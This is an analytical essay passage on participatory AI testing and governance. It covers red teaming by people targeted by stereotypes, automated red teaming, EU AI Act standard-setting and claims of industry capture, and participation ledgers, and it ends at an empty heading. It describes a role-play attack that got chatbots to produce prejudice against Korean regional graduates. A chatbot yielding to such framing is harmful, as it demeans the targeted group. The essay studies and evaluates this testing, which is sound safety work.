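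Kennedy and colleagues conclude that such exercises produce meaningful results and that other countries could copy them. But they do not count the faults, rank them by severity or compare the participants with a company's own red team. Several of the co-authors work for Humane Intelligence, and one works for the Singaporean authority, so they are partly assessing their own events. The ARIA contest shows that a public body can recruit 457 testers, but it does not show that they found anything 20 professionals would have missed.

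There is some reason to expect different testers to find different faults. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, cite research suggesting that most red teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, which draws on interviews with 22 people who build or use red teaming datasets, found that interviewees' disciplines influenced whether they treated red teaming as open exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. People who take these different approaches may well find different faults, but the interviews did not measure that.

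### Testers who are targets of a stereotype

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied people who tested chatbots for prejudice against their own group. In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a disparaging word for universities outside the Seoul area. Graduates of these universities often face discrimination from employers and even in dating. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates from these universities through two online forums, after asking applicants how the stereotype had affected them.

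Each participant had a 20-minute introduction and then up to 45 minutes to try to make a chatbot produce text prejudiced against regional graduates. Participants chose the chatbot, usually ChatGPT, and could adapt six types of ready-made prompt. They judged for themselves whether each attack had worked.

The participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as unclear. Asking the chatbot to play a prejudiced character worked in 26 of 37 attempts. Many prompts drew on personal experience. A private tutor had heard that parents in one area wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. The tutor asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a graduate of a regional university and then criticizes the graduate to a friend.

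Participants also objected to answers that an outsider might have found acceptable. Some chatbots described discrimination as a fact of life and advised graduates to overcome it by their own efforts. Participants consistently rated such answers as harmful because the advice made dealing with prejudice the responsibility of its targets.

However, the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether these testers found more or different faults than others would have. As a comparison, the researchers could have asked graduates of Seoul universities to attack the same chatbots for the same 45 minutes. The 52 successes may be due to the participants' experience, the prompts the researchers supplied, or chatbots that anyone could provoke. Most participants were surprised at how readily the chatbots produced stereotypes, which fits the last explanation. One participant believed that people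 without experience of the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions", but the study did not test this.

Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that did compare groups. When medical professionals joined red teams for healthcare AI, they identified critical clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. This directly supports putting a pharmacist on the hospital's test team, though it doesn't show how much of the gain came from having more testers. In research on stereotypes, members of the targeted group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. This finding is about how people judge faults rather than how they find them, but judgement affects how many faults are counted. If only outsiders mark the results, they may record an insulting answer as safe even though a tester found it.

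### Harm to testers, pay and support

Kim and colleagues also measured how the work affected the 20 testers. Distress rose sharply, by an average of 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about six in seven testers finished the task more distressed than they started. Negative feelings rose by a similar amount. Testers also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less well of their group, but their self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly.

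Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Some participants began to believe the chatbot's statements about regional graduates. One explained that the statements seemed to be what other people secretly thought.

But most participants viewed the experience positively and were willing to do it again. Fourteen thought 45 minutes was too short. Some felt proud when an attack worked, even though the answer hurt them, and many hoped their work would protect others. The study had no comparison group that read equally harmful answers about someone else, so it can't separate the effect of reading attacks on one's own identity from the effect of reading unpleasant content in general. It also didn't follow participants long enough to show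 whether the changes lasted.

These reactions occurred despite unusually careful precautions. The researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and participants could stop at any time with full pay. Afterwards, participants took a break with a breathing exercise, attended a debriefing and received information about free counselling.

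A company would find this level of care hard to provide for hundreds of testers. Five of the 20 participants reacted this badly, but with so few people the true share could plausibly be from 9 to 49 per cent. A company with 400 similar testers would need to be ready to support between about 35 and 200 of them. Screening reduces the danger but may also exclude people with the worst experiences of discrimination, whose knowledge the organisers presumably want most.

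Each participant received $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, or $15 to $19 an hour. Kim and colleagues argue that pay should reflect mental effort, emotional strain and knowledge from experience, and that organisers should treat such testers as experts, not as interchangeable crowdworkers. A hospital that paid its pharmacist a professional fee for a day's testing but gave a patient only bus fare would be valuing the patient's contribution at almost nothing before knowing what either would find.

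The researchers also recommend rewarding testers for recording safe answers. Their own exercise counted only prejudiced answers as successes, so participants had to hope that a chatbot would insult them. One participant failed at every attempt and still felt ashamed of trying to make a chatbot call regional graduates inferior. Recording safe answers would give testers something else to look for, and developers could use those answers to improve the model.

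### What testers find and what they prefer

Asking testers how evaluations should work is easier than counting the faults they find. One method is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts rate a list of proposals, see how the whole group answered and rate them again. In a two-round study in 2026, 121 people in four groups reached agreement on 27 of 32 evaluation practices.

The groups disagreed on how to prepare a test. Participants from AI laboratories liked piloting (trying out a test on a small scale) but not readiness checks that outsiders could verify. Those from institutes and regulators wanted both, while auditors disliked both.

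The laboratories' answers fit their interests, since a company can run a pilot privately, but a check by outsiders might delay the test or expose its weaknesses. The auditors' answers are more surprising, because they check other people's work for a living. They may see both steps as extra work for the same fee, or prefer to decide for themselves when a test is ready, but these are guesses.

These preferences do not show who is better at finding faults. An auditor who dislikes pilots might find more of the dangerous doses than a regulator who insists on pilots. Agreement on 27 practices does not show that they work either, because participants may move towards the majority after seeing its answers.

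Preferences can still affect which faults testers find, because they influence how organisations prepare and run tests. A good pilot might have caught some of the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam. An outside readiness check might reveal that a dosing test has no questions about patients with failing kidneys.

Delphi studies can also influence official-looking guidance. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that Evals-Consensus, a project on evaluation practice, launched consensus guidance after a public consultation and a Delphi process. Individuals and organisations from around the world signed a statement supporting it. The guidance may help evaluators adopt common methods, but someone would still have to test whether those who follow it catch more faults.

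### Can software do the same work more cheaply?

If software found the same faults at lower cost, it would matter less which people did the testing. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes manual red teaming as slow, expensive and sometimes inconsistent. In automated red teaming, a language model typically writes attacks, sends them to the system under test and uses the replies to identify which attacks work.

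Automated attacks can cost far less than human ones. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a method for attacking AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), generated successful attacks for an average of no more than $0.10 each. Kim and colleagues paid their participants a total of $760, about $15 for each attack that participants rated as successful. The two projects looked for different faults, and the Korean sessions also included surveys and interviews. But even if those took up most of the money, the human attacks would still have cost many times more.

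Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, acknowledges recent studies in which automated red teaming found more faults than people did, at lower cost, on standard safety benchmarks. But developers choose the harms in a benchmark in advance, so even a thorough search of those harms will miss any that the developers left out. AutoRedClaw's measure of coverage has this limitation because it counts combinations of risk category and attack strategy. That number was still growing as the software generated more attacks, but even a complete set of combinations would not reveal a missing category.

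Language is one such gap. Gaikwad found that non-English prompts to a current open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, produced harms that English benchmarks had missed. Dialect can matter too. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* cites research by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements. A test written only in standard English could not have revealed these associations.

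Gaikwad concludes that testing needs evaluators who work in different settings from the developers. That is a good reason to involve outsiders in listing the harms to test for, but a weaker reason to have them write every prompt. Once a Korean speaker has pointed out a missing stereotype, software can generate thousands of variations on it overnight. A capable model might also suggest missing languages or harms, though it could share its developers' blind spots.

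Human testers have the same problem if organisers give them a fixed list. The CAMLIS teams worked within six risk categories, and the ARIA participants within three scenarios.

Judging the answers may also still require people. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which human red teams were better than automated methods at uncovering stereotypes that depend on context or culture. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. But software that marks an answer as safe when regional graduates find it insulting will repeat the mistake every time, so its low cost doesn't help unless someone from that group checks a sample.

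A hospital could therefore have a small mixed group look for new kinds of fault, then use software to measure how common each one is. Suppose a nurse notices that the chatbot reads "10U", an abbreviation for ten units of insulin, as 100. Software could try the abbreviation in prompts about hundreds of drugs and patients, and a pharmacist could check some of the results. For offensive content, this would also spare testers from provoking the same insult repeatedly.

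Even a perfect automated search of the model would miss some faults. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red teaming for concentrating on models and neglecting how they interact with users and their surroundings. For example, software that sends questions straight to the hospital's model will never detect that nurses miss a warning because they don't scroll down to it.

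## Do companies gain more influence over the text than others?

Testers may find that nurses overlook a dosing chatbot's warning, but the supplier can ignore the finding unless a law, contract or standard makes it act. The people who write the standard therefore help decide which faults companies must fix. Critics say that companies have captured this work in Europe, meaning that they steer rules meant to bind them towards their own interests. The charge combines four claims that need different evidence:

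- Presence. Companies have more people in the room than other groups do. A list of members and their employers would settle this.
- Access. Companies spend more time with the drafters, or do the drafting themselves. To check this, outsiders would need to know who edits each text and who attends which meetings.
- Change in the text. Drafts change because companies ask for it. The evidence would be successive drafts and a record of who requested what.
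- Change against the public interest. The new wording protects people less well than the old. Judging this requires a view of what the standard should achieve, which the law often leaves open.

Any of these claims can be true even if the next one is false. For example, suppose an engineer persuades a committee to replace required retests that no hospital could keep up with. The engineer has changed the text, but patients may be safer as a result.

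Influence over the text is also hard to measure. Suppose the committee accepts 20 of 100 requests from companies and 5 of 25 from campaigners. Both groups succeed a fifth of the time, but companies change the text four times as often. Counting requests would also miss any company that didn't need to make one because the first draft already followed its internal policy.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts who write the AI Act standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify 143 people who appeared to be involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16 per cent) and 13 from civil society (9 per cent).

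The European Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants" in JTC 21. But a year later it cited a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group had sent out in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts.

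The two counts may differ in how they treat consultants. The result for Corporate Europe Observatory's 143 people depends heavily on that choice:

| Consultants counted with companies | Companies' side | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 78 (55%) | 65 (45%) |
| 12 | 66 (46%) | 77 (54%) |
| None | 54 (38%) | 89 (62%) |

The companies' side would lose its majority if only seven of the 24 consultants were counted elsewhere. Self-employed consultants could reasonably tick "independent" on a questionnaire, but nobody outside the committee can check how many did, because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

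It is not obvious whether to count consultants as part of industry. Some may speak for large clients, but Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, warns that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit their own interests, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

The two counts also covered different people. The Commission said more than 200 experts had registered, so the LinkedIn search missed at least 57. If there were exactly 200, companies and consultancies would make up less than half if they supplied at most 21 of the missing 57. Consultants may be more likely to mention their membership online because they sell their expertise, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who advertises it. The questionnaire could have the opposite bias if people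 who care about inclusiveness were more likely to answer.

The Commission could not resolve this from its own records. The membership list it can see gives each expert's national standards body but not their employer, so the basis for its earlier statement about an industry majority is unclear.

Numbers alone give little support to the complaint that a few large technology companies dominate. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees of Microsoft, four of IBM, two of Amazon and at least one of Google. That is at least 11 people, compared with 13 from civil society.

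Industry's majority is clearer in some national committees, which matter because national bodies cast the votes. In France, companies made up more than half of the AI committee and civil society 4 per cent. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 listed members came from industry. Britain's committee had two civil society members out of 89, though its vote cannot decide whether an AI Act standard passes.

### Who does the drafting

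Most members of a standards committee write very little. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. If so, who employs those five matters more than who the other hundred or so members are.

Large companies have several ways to be among the five. A company with offices in several EU countries can join the standards body in each and place an employee in each delegation. One expert described an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who, it turned out, "all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, also saw experts from different countries defend comments by colleagues from the same company.

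Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee agreed, so they cannot simply substitute their employer's view. But they can defend that position with more or less enthusiasm, and an expert on the committee said "the real influence" lies there.

The interviews are weaker evidence than the headcounts. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and it spoke to just over ten people, several of them anonymously. But academic research supports part of what the interviewees said. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, also interviewed JTC 21 experts and found that those from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money to take part.

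Other groups have some access too. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group. According to ETUC, the Commission also received the draft on risk management before the public enquiry.

Companies have a further advantage because many European standards start from texts by ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies, where campaigners have fewer rights to take part. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of these international texts, and six of the editors represented companies. One of the six, a Microsoft employee, edited ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and then became JTC 21's editor for the same subject.

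### Two disputes over wording

The best-documented dispute over the text was about that standard. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. The Commission rejected it.

A related dispute concerned the word "risk". In ISO/IEC 42001 it means risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a supplier could weigh the chance of harming patients against lost profit and conclude that its overall risk was low. The same expert said that nobody on the international committee had challenged this definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

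In both disputes, companies or texts they had edited set the starting point, but the Commission objected and the committee had to depart from it. These cases support the claim about access better than the claim that companies control the final text. The companies may still have gained time, because the argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate, but a company that sells in many countries also has a legitimate reason to prefer one set of rules for all of them.

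Vague wording can have causes other than lobbying. Gornet found that standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by keeping their texts general, and warned that the main AI Act standard on trustworthiness might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. For example, a standard that requires a chatbot to be "sufficiently accurate" for all patients would suit a supplier whose chatbot does badly with kidney patients, but the committee might have chosen those words because its members could not agree on a number.

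For most of the standards, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Participants are supposed to keep working drafts confidential and not reveal who else attended the meetings. Outsiders could compare the draft of EN 18286 that went to public enquiry with the final version, but they would not know who had asked for earlier changes.

### Six drafts for selected experts

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to take six of the most delayed drafts out of the usual process. A small group of "already-active experts" would finish each text and send it to the working group for information and final comments. In *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, Bertuzzi (2025) called this suspension of consensus unprecedented. Specialists on the committee strongly opposed it, and critics argued that it broke the standards bodies' own rules. According to *Speed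 vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, the drafts deal with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where choices about people's rights are hardest to avoid.

The public can still comment on the drafts, but the comments may come too late to affect the first edition. CEN-CENELEC says that if JTC 21 skips the final vote after a positive enquiry, it will deal with the comments in the next version. A patients' association might point out, for example, that a draft lets suppliers test dosing software without any kidney patients. Even if the association were right, it could have to wait for the second edition, while the Commission cited the first and suppliers gained a presumption of conformity from it.

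The shortcut does not necessarily favour companies, because suspending consensus also takes away their power to hold up a strict clause, and consumer and worker organisations were consulted along with the EU institutions. But choosing drafters from people who are already active favours those who could afford to take part. CEN and CENELEC's announcement did not name the experts or their employers.

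Some of the critics' concerns had an effect. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the committee's chair worked with convenors and project leaders on a plan that took them into account, and that the working group on quality management agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 on 14 October, the day the standards bodies' three-day meeting began. EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to gain legal effect, therefore left its working group through the ordinary process. The shortcut was supposed to make the delayed standards available by the end of 2026, but the other standards were still in development in late October 2026.

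### What the Ombudsman decided

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, and the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. By the following spring, the Commission had answered most of the questions about its own role. Anjinho then asked the Commission what legal means it had to make the standards bodies more open, in a letter of 30 April 2026 titled *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, but had not decided whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants.

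The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press for more transparency and suggested improvements. She announced these suggestions two days later.

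The Ombudsman's decision clears the Commission of failing in its duties, but it does not settle whether companies have captured JTC 21, because the standards bodies are private associations outside the Ombudsman's remit. Even when the Commission supervises a committee properly, one group on it can have more influence than the others.

### The Code of Practice

The EU used a different method to write its voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, led the drafting. The process had about 1,000 participants and four working groups. The model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs.

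Corporate Europe Observatory objected that other participants could not attend these workshops, and predicted that model developers would do most of the work. Google complained that other participants outnumbered developers. Both complaints can be correct, because developers can be outnumbered and still have more access to the chairs. If the chairs spent two hours with 20 developers and two hours with a working group of 250, each developer would get six minutes and each member of the working group about half a minute.

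It made sense to talk to developers separately, because they know how their models work and may be unwilling to discuss security in front of competitors and campaigners. But the Code applies only to companies that sign it, so a developer can threaten not to sign if it dislikes the text. No other participant has that kind of leverage, and developers would have it even without the workshops.

Unlike JTC 21's working drafts, the drafts of the Code were public, so anyone can follow the text on a disputed point. One dispute concerned which large-scale risks the developers of the most advanced models had to assess:

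- The second draft, from December 2024, included large-scale illegal discrimination among the main risks to assess.
- The third draft, from March 2025, had four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination moved to a list of further risks for developers to consider, which also covered other fundamental rights and child sexual abuse material.
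- The final text, from July 2025, kept the same four compulsory risks. But it made fundamental rights part of the process by which developers must look for further risks, and named child sexual abuse material as an example to consider.

The comparison shows that protection for fundamental rights weakened between the second and third drafts and recovered somewhat in the final text. A developer now has to consider discrimination but need not assess the risk in full if it concludes that its model poses no such risk on a large scale.

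The drafts do not show why the text changed. Each side may have influenced one revision, since developers had an interest in a shorter compulsory list and campaigners had an interest in restoring what the third draft had weakened. The changes in the third draft could also have a legal explanation. The AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and the chairs may have concluded that weaker models can discriminate or produce abusive images just as easily.

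To separate these explanations, researchers would need the written submissions, workshop notes and the chairs' reasons for each change. Developers' influence would be a more likely explanation if only they had asked for the shorter list, shortly before it appeared, and a less likely one if academics and public authorities had asked for it too. Even if only developers had asked, a chair might have made the change anyway.

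### Opening up the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory proposed four remedies for JTC 21: publishing the experts' affiliations, making consultants declare their clients, publishing minutes and working documents, and balancing the committee's membership. The first two would mainly help outsiders test the claims about presence and access. Minutes and working documents would also show how the text changed, and a more balanced membership might change the outcome.

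The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules, and that publishing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests. CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, so free drafts might cost them money. But that is no reason to keep the experts' employers secret, since disclosing them would not reduce sales. The Commission also cited data protection, but some national bodies already publish who sits on their AI committees, so publication is evidently possible in at least some countries.

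Declaring clients is more complicated, because a consultant may have dozens and owe some of them confidentiality. A narrower rule could cover only clients who pay for work on the standard or sell products the standard would affect. A consultant who could not name such a client would have to stay out of the discussion. Several of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suspect that large companies pay consultants to represent them in countries where the companies have no office, and the rule would also address that concern.

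Minutes would help only if they recorded reasons. A patients' association learns little from a note that "the group agreed to delete clause 7". If the minutes also recorded which employers had asked for the deletion and why, the association could challenge the argument at the public enquiry. The Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect, so the court ruling on finished standards does not cover them. That may be correct in law, but the committee makes most of its choices before a standard has legal effect.

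Balancing the committee by adding members would be expensive. To hold a third of JTC 21's 143 places, civil society would need 48 people instead of 13, and few civil society groups could spare the staff even with EU grants. Balancing the small groups that write the standards would be cheaper. If five people draft a standard, public funding for two of them might do more for balance than 35 extra seats in meetings where most people only listen.

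EU legislators will soon have a chance to write such rules into law. On 7 October 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one that has governed European standardisation since 2012 (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The proposal aims to produce standards faster and give smaller companies more representation (EUbusiness, 2026, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*). Including more small firms might reduce the influence of the largest ones, but small firms would not necessarily side with patients against suppliers.

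### Letting the Commission write contested rules

Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw want to take the most contested standards away from private committees. Under their proposal, the standards bodies would keep standards that mainly make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would oversee the writing of "common specifications" where a product affects many groups, particularly if their interests conflict with the provider's or the need to protect them is politically disputed.

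The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) similarly suggested common specifications for safety and fundamental rights concerns that harmonised standards fail to address. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) goes further and proposes forbidding the use of standards to define fundamental rights or ethical values. Legislators would then have to settle more of these questions themselves.

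DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, objects that common specifications would undermine a successful public-private partnership, move Europe away from international standards and make trade harder. Its members benefit from an industry-led system, so it has an interest in keeping that system. But a supplier that had to follow one accuracy test in Europe and another elsewhere would face extra costs, and might pass them on to hospitals. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's trade board, describes the procedures for drafting such rules as unclear. A careless Commission could in theory consult fewer people than JTC 21 does.

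Yeung and Shaw call for more work on the criteria for their two tracks, which would also be hard to keep apart. A standard for dosing software concerns health and safety, which suggests the first track. But patients, nurses and suppliers have conflicting interests in whether the software misses more dangerous doses or raises more false alarms, which suggests the second. The Commission could make that choice itself and leave the method for measuring errors to the committee.

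Moving the work to the Commission would make companies' influence easier to trace, but it would not end lobbying. The Commission ran the Code of Practice process, with independent chairs, and developers still had separate access to the drafters. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one working group, the Commission replied that it did not hold them. If the Commission ran the meetings, it would have the minutes, and EU law would require it to release them unless it could justify a refusal.

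## Does taking part change decisions?

Minutes can show who asked for a change and who refused it, but a request can succeed in the meeting and still fail later. A patients' association might persuade a supplier to make its dosing chatbot ask about kidney function, only for the question to disappear in the next update. To find out whether taking part makes a difference, someone has to follow the input after the meeting ends. Its uptake has four stages:

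- Recorded. Someone writes the input down in terms that the person who gave it would accept.
- Answered. The people in charge say what they will do about it and why.
- Acted on. They change the test, the standard or the system.
- Still in force. The change survives the next update.

Suppose 40 patients attend a hospital's meeting about the chatbot and make ten requests. The hospital records eight, answers five and acts on three, but one of the three changes is lost when the supplier replaces the model. Two of the ten requests have had a lasting effect. Attendance doesn't measure this, because it would be 40 even if the hospital had recorded none of the requests.

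Participation is token when participants have no real chance of changing the decision. A single refusal doesn't prove tokenism, because the hospital may have good reasons to refuse and may explain them. Years of recorded requests that led to no changes would be stronger evidence. An accepted request doesn't prove influence either, since the supplier may have planned the change anyway. Outsiders can see, for example, that the EU's Code of Practice changed between drafts, but not whose input changed it. Collective Constitutional AI reached the third stage, but Anthropic still writes Claude's constitution itself.

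### Allegheny County's screening tool

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using software that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone reports them to the county's child welfare hotline. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) compared the official record of public involvement with what affected people had said elsewhere. They read 22 documents, eight about Allegheny and the rest about police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland. The Allegheny documents were the county's 2014 request for bids, a report on the model's development, an ethical review with the county's response, evaluations of the process and the impact, two versions of an FAQ, and evaluation findings from 2024.

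In a 2019 study by Brown and colleagues, affected families objected that such tools treat poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena found no official document showing that the county received, considered or rejected this objection.

The process evaluation does record a different concern. People at community meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already had. The external stakeholders the evaluation names include caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents identifies an affected family as a participant.

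The ethical review concentrated on accuracy and found "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". The 2024 evaluation measured how accurately the tool classified families and how much the share of reports accepted by staff for investigation differed by race. An independent study from 2022 found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children, which staff reduced to 9 per cent by using their own judgement. Accuracy and racial disparity are both important to measure, but a tool could do well on both and still penalise poverty.

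In a hypothetical county, poor and better-off parents mistreat their children equally often, but neighbours and clinics report 30 per cent of poor families to the authorities and only 10 per cent of the others. A tool that predicts these reports will correctly give poor families higher scores, so it will look accurate. If Black and white families in the county are equally poor, it may also show no racial disparity. To answer the families' objection, the evaluators would have had to ask whether poverty should count as risk.

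Allegheny County describes its process as a model of responsible AI governance. Its FAQ says that community engagement "has been a priority for the County throughout the project" and reports six project-specific meetings, including three early ones to collect feedback from external stakeholders. The county also held a competitive procurement, commissioned an outside ethical review and had the process and results evaluated. Many public bodies do less, and critics could examine the county's reasoning only because these documents are public. The advocacy groups at the meetings may also have argued on the families' behalf.

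A study of documents cannot rule out that families attended meetings without being mentioned in the minutes, or that officials discussed and rejected the poverty objection without recording it. Five of the eight documents also predate the 2019 study, so they could not have addressed it, although the objection is probably older. Rhema Vaithianathan co-wrote that study and was lead author of the report on the model's development, so at least one of the tool's developers knew of the objection.

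Pandey and Saxena attribute the gap to the categories an agency chooses before anyone speaks. A form may have a space for concerns about data security but none for "do not build this". They argue that better-run meetings cannot solve this, and that participants need legal authority from outside the agency. Their three cases, chosen for their differences, make this explanation plausible but do not prove that it holds generally. In the Detroit case, their account of the city council's debate on facial recognition relies on a radio station's report, which may have left out replies to the objectors.

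They also propose that repeatedly getting no answer harms the people who speak up. Tawana Petty, who had campaigned for years against facial recognition in Detroit, described herself as "beyond exhausted". One campaigner's account can't show how common this strain is. It differs from the distress of testers who read insults about their own group because it comes from being ignored.

### A ledger of commitments

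Even an agency that accepts a request may forget it when the software changes. To prevent this, *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a participation ledger. This database links each contribution to the changes it led to and to a test that evaluators can repeat on every new version.

Each contribution comes with a record of who made it (names can be left out) and in what role, how they were recruited, what they consented to, what they were paid and how others may reuse their work. A steward, often a community organisation, looks after the participants' interests. The steward can issue a "capability voucher", a request for the organisation running the system to pause or restrict one of the system's functions. The voucher only works if that organisation has agreed to honour it, for instance in a purchasing contract.

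Mushkani works through an example in which residents use an image generator to help redesign a waterfront:

1. At a workshop, participants notice that pictures of the promenade leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs.
2. A facilitator, acting as steward, records the prompt, the participants' reasons, and the terms for consent, privacy and payment.
3. The developers change the shared prompt template and add a rule that pictures must show ramps and continuous paths. They link this change to the participants' complaint.
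4. They also create a test, which consists of a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that the participants defined.
5. Version 1 of the model passes, and the organisation switches on the image generator for its consultations.
6. Version 2 fails the same test, and the ledger records the failure.
7. The steward issues a voucher that pauses the image generator until the developers have fixed the fault and the model passes again.
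8. The people who contributed the test receive a credit for catching the fault, which the organisation can convert into payment.

The complaint has gone through all four stages of uptake without the participants having to attend another meeting to defend it. Someone still has to choose the pass mark and the number of pictures. If a model passes when at least 18 of 20 pictures show a proper path, one that gets 85 per cent right in the long run would pass about 40 per cent of the time, and one that gets 95 per cent right would fail about 8 per cent of the time. With 200 pictures and a pass mark of 180, the weaker model would pass only about 3 per cent of the time and the stronger one would almost never fail. Because a failure can shut down a service, a test that is too small would cause disputes.

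The waterfront case is an illustration, and Mushkani reports no long-term use of the ledger in a working public service. The paper's practical check showed only that representative entries fitted the database format. Mushkani also searched the public documents of four participatory urban planning projects for the information the ledger requires. Only one stated what participants were paid. Three partly described how contributions had led to changes, and the fourth did not describe this at all. Mushkani had co-written research on at least three of the four, so even projects close to the ledger's author had not published all the information it requires.

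A ledger can also mislead if developers link a change only to the contributions that suit them, or if participants submit many trivial tests to earn credits. Mushkani suggests letting stewards co-sign changes and giving credit only for tests that stay in use over several releases. Mushkani also warns that organisations may fill in the fields without giving up any power, and that detailed records could expose participants to surveillance.

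Pandey and Saxena's criticism applies here too, because a ledger favours requests that developers can turn into tests. For part of the Allegheny objection, evaluators could check that two family records get the same score when they differ only in whether the parents had received welfare benefits. But a demand that the county stop scoring families has no before-and-after test. The ledger could record the demand, and an auditor could see that no change had followed, but the county could still ignore it.

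### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

Participants whose advice has no effect can resign. Resigning takes away some of the credibility the organisation gained from their presence, but it also ends whatever influence they had.

The digital rights organisation Access Now joined the non-profit Partnership on AI in about 2019. In *Artificial intelligence*, which announced the move, it hoped for ways to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" and warned that ethical principles were not enough without binding safeguards. Access Now published its resignation letter on 13 October 2020, complaining of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly.

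More than half of the Partnership on AI's 100-plus members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), so a shortage of civil society members was not the problem. But Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, while Amazon and Microsoft, also members, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition. The Partnership had published educational material on the subject without taking a position. A body that depends on agreement between sellers and opponents of a product can hardly call for a ban on it, so part of the dispute was about policy rather than token participation.

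Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that its programmes had been running for only two years. She pointed to Facebook and Microsoft's role in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced other companies, but she declined to name them, so outsiders could not check the claim.

Access Now's resignation from the Partnership on AI had little visible effect. *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (2020) announced that Lyons would leave, but that may have had nothing to do with Access Now. In its annual report for 2020, the Partnership praised its own "successes in consensus-building". Amazon and Microsoft had already suspended sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during the largest protests in the country's history. Public pressure is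 a more likely cause of those decisions than discussions within the Partnership.

### The resignations from Axon's ethics board

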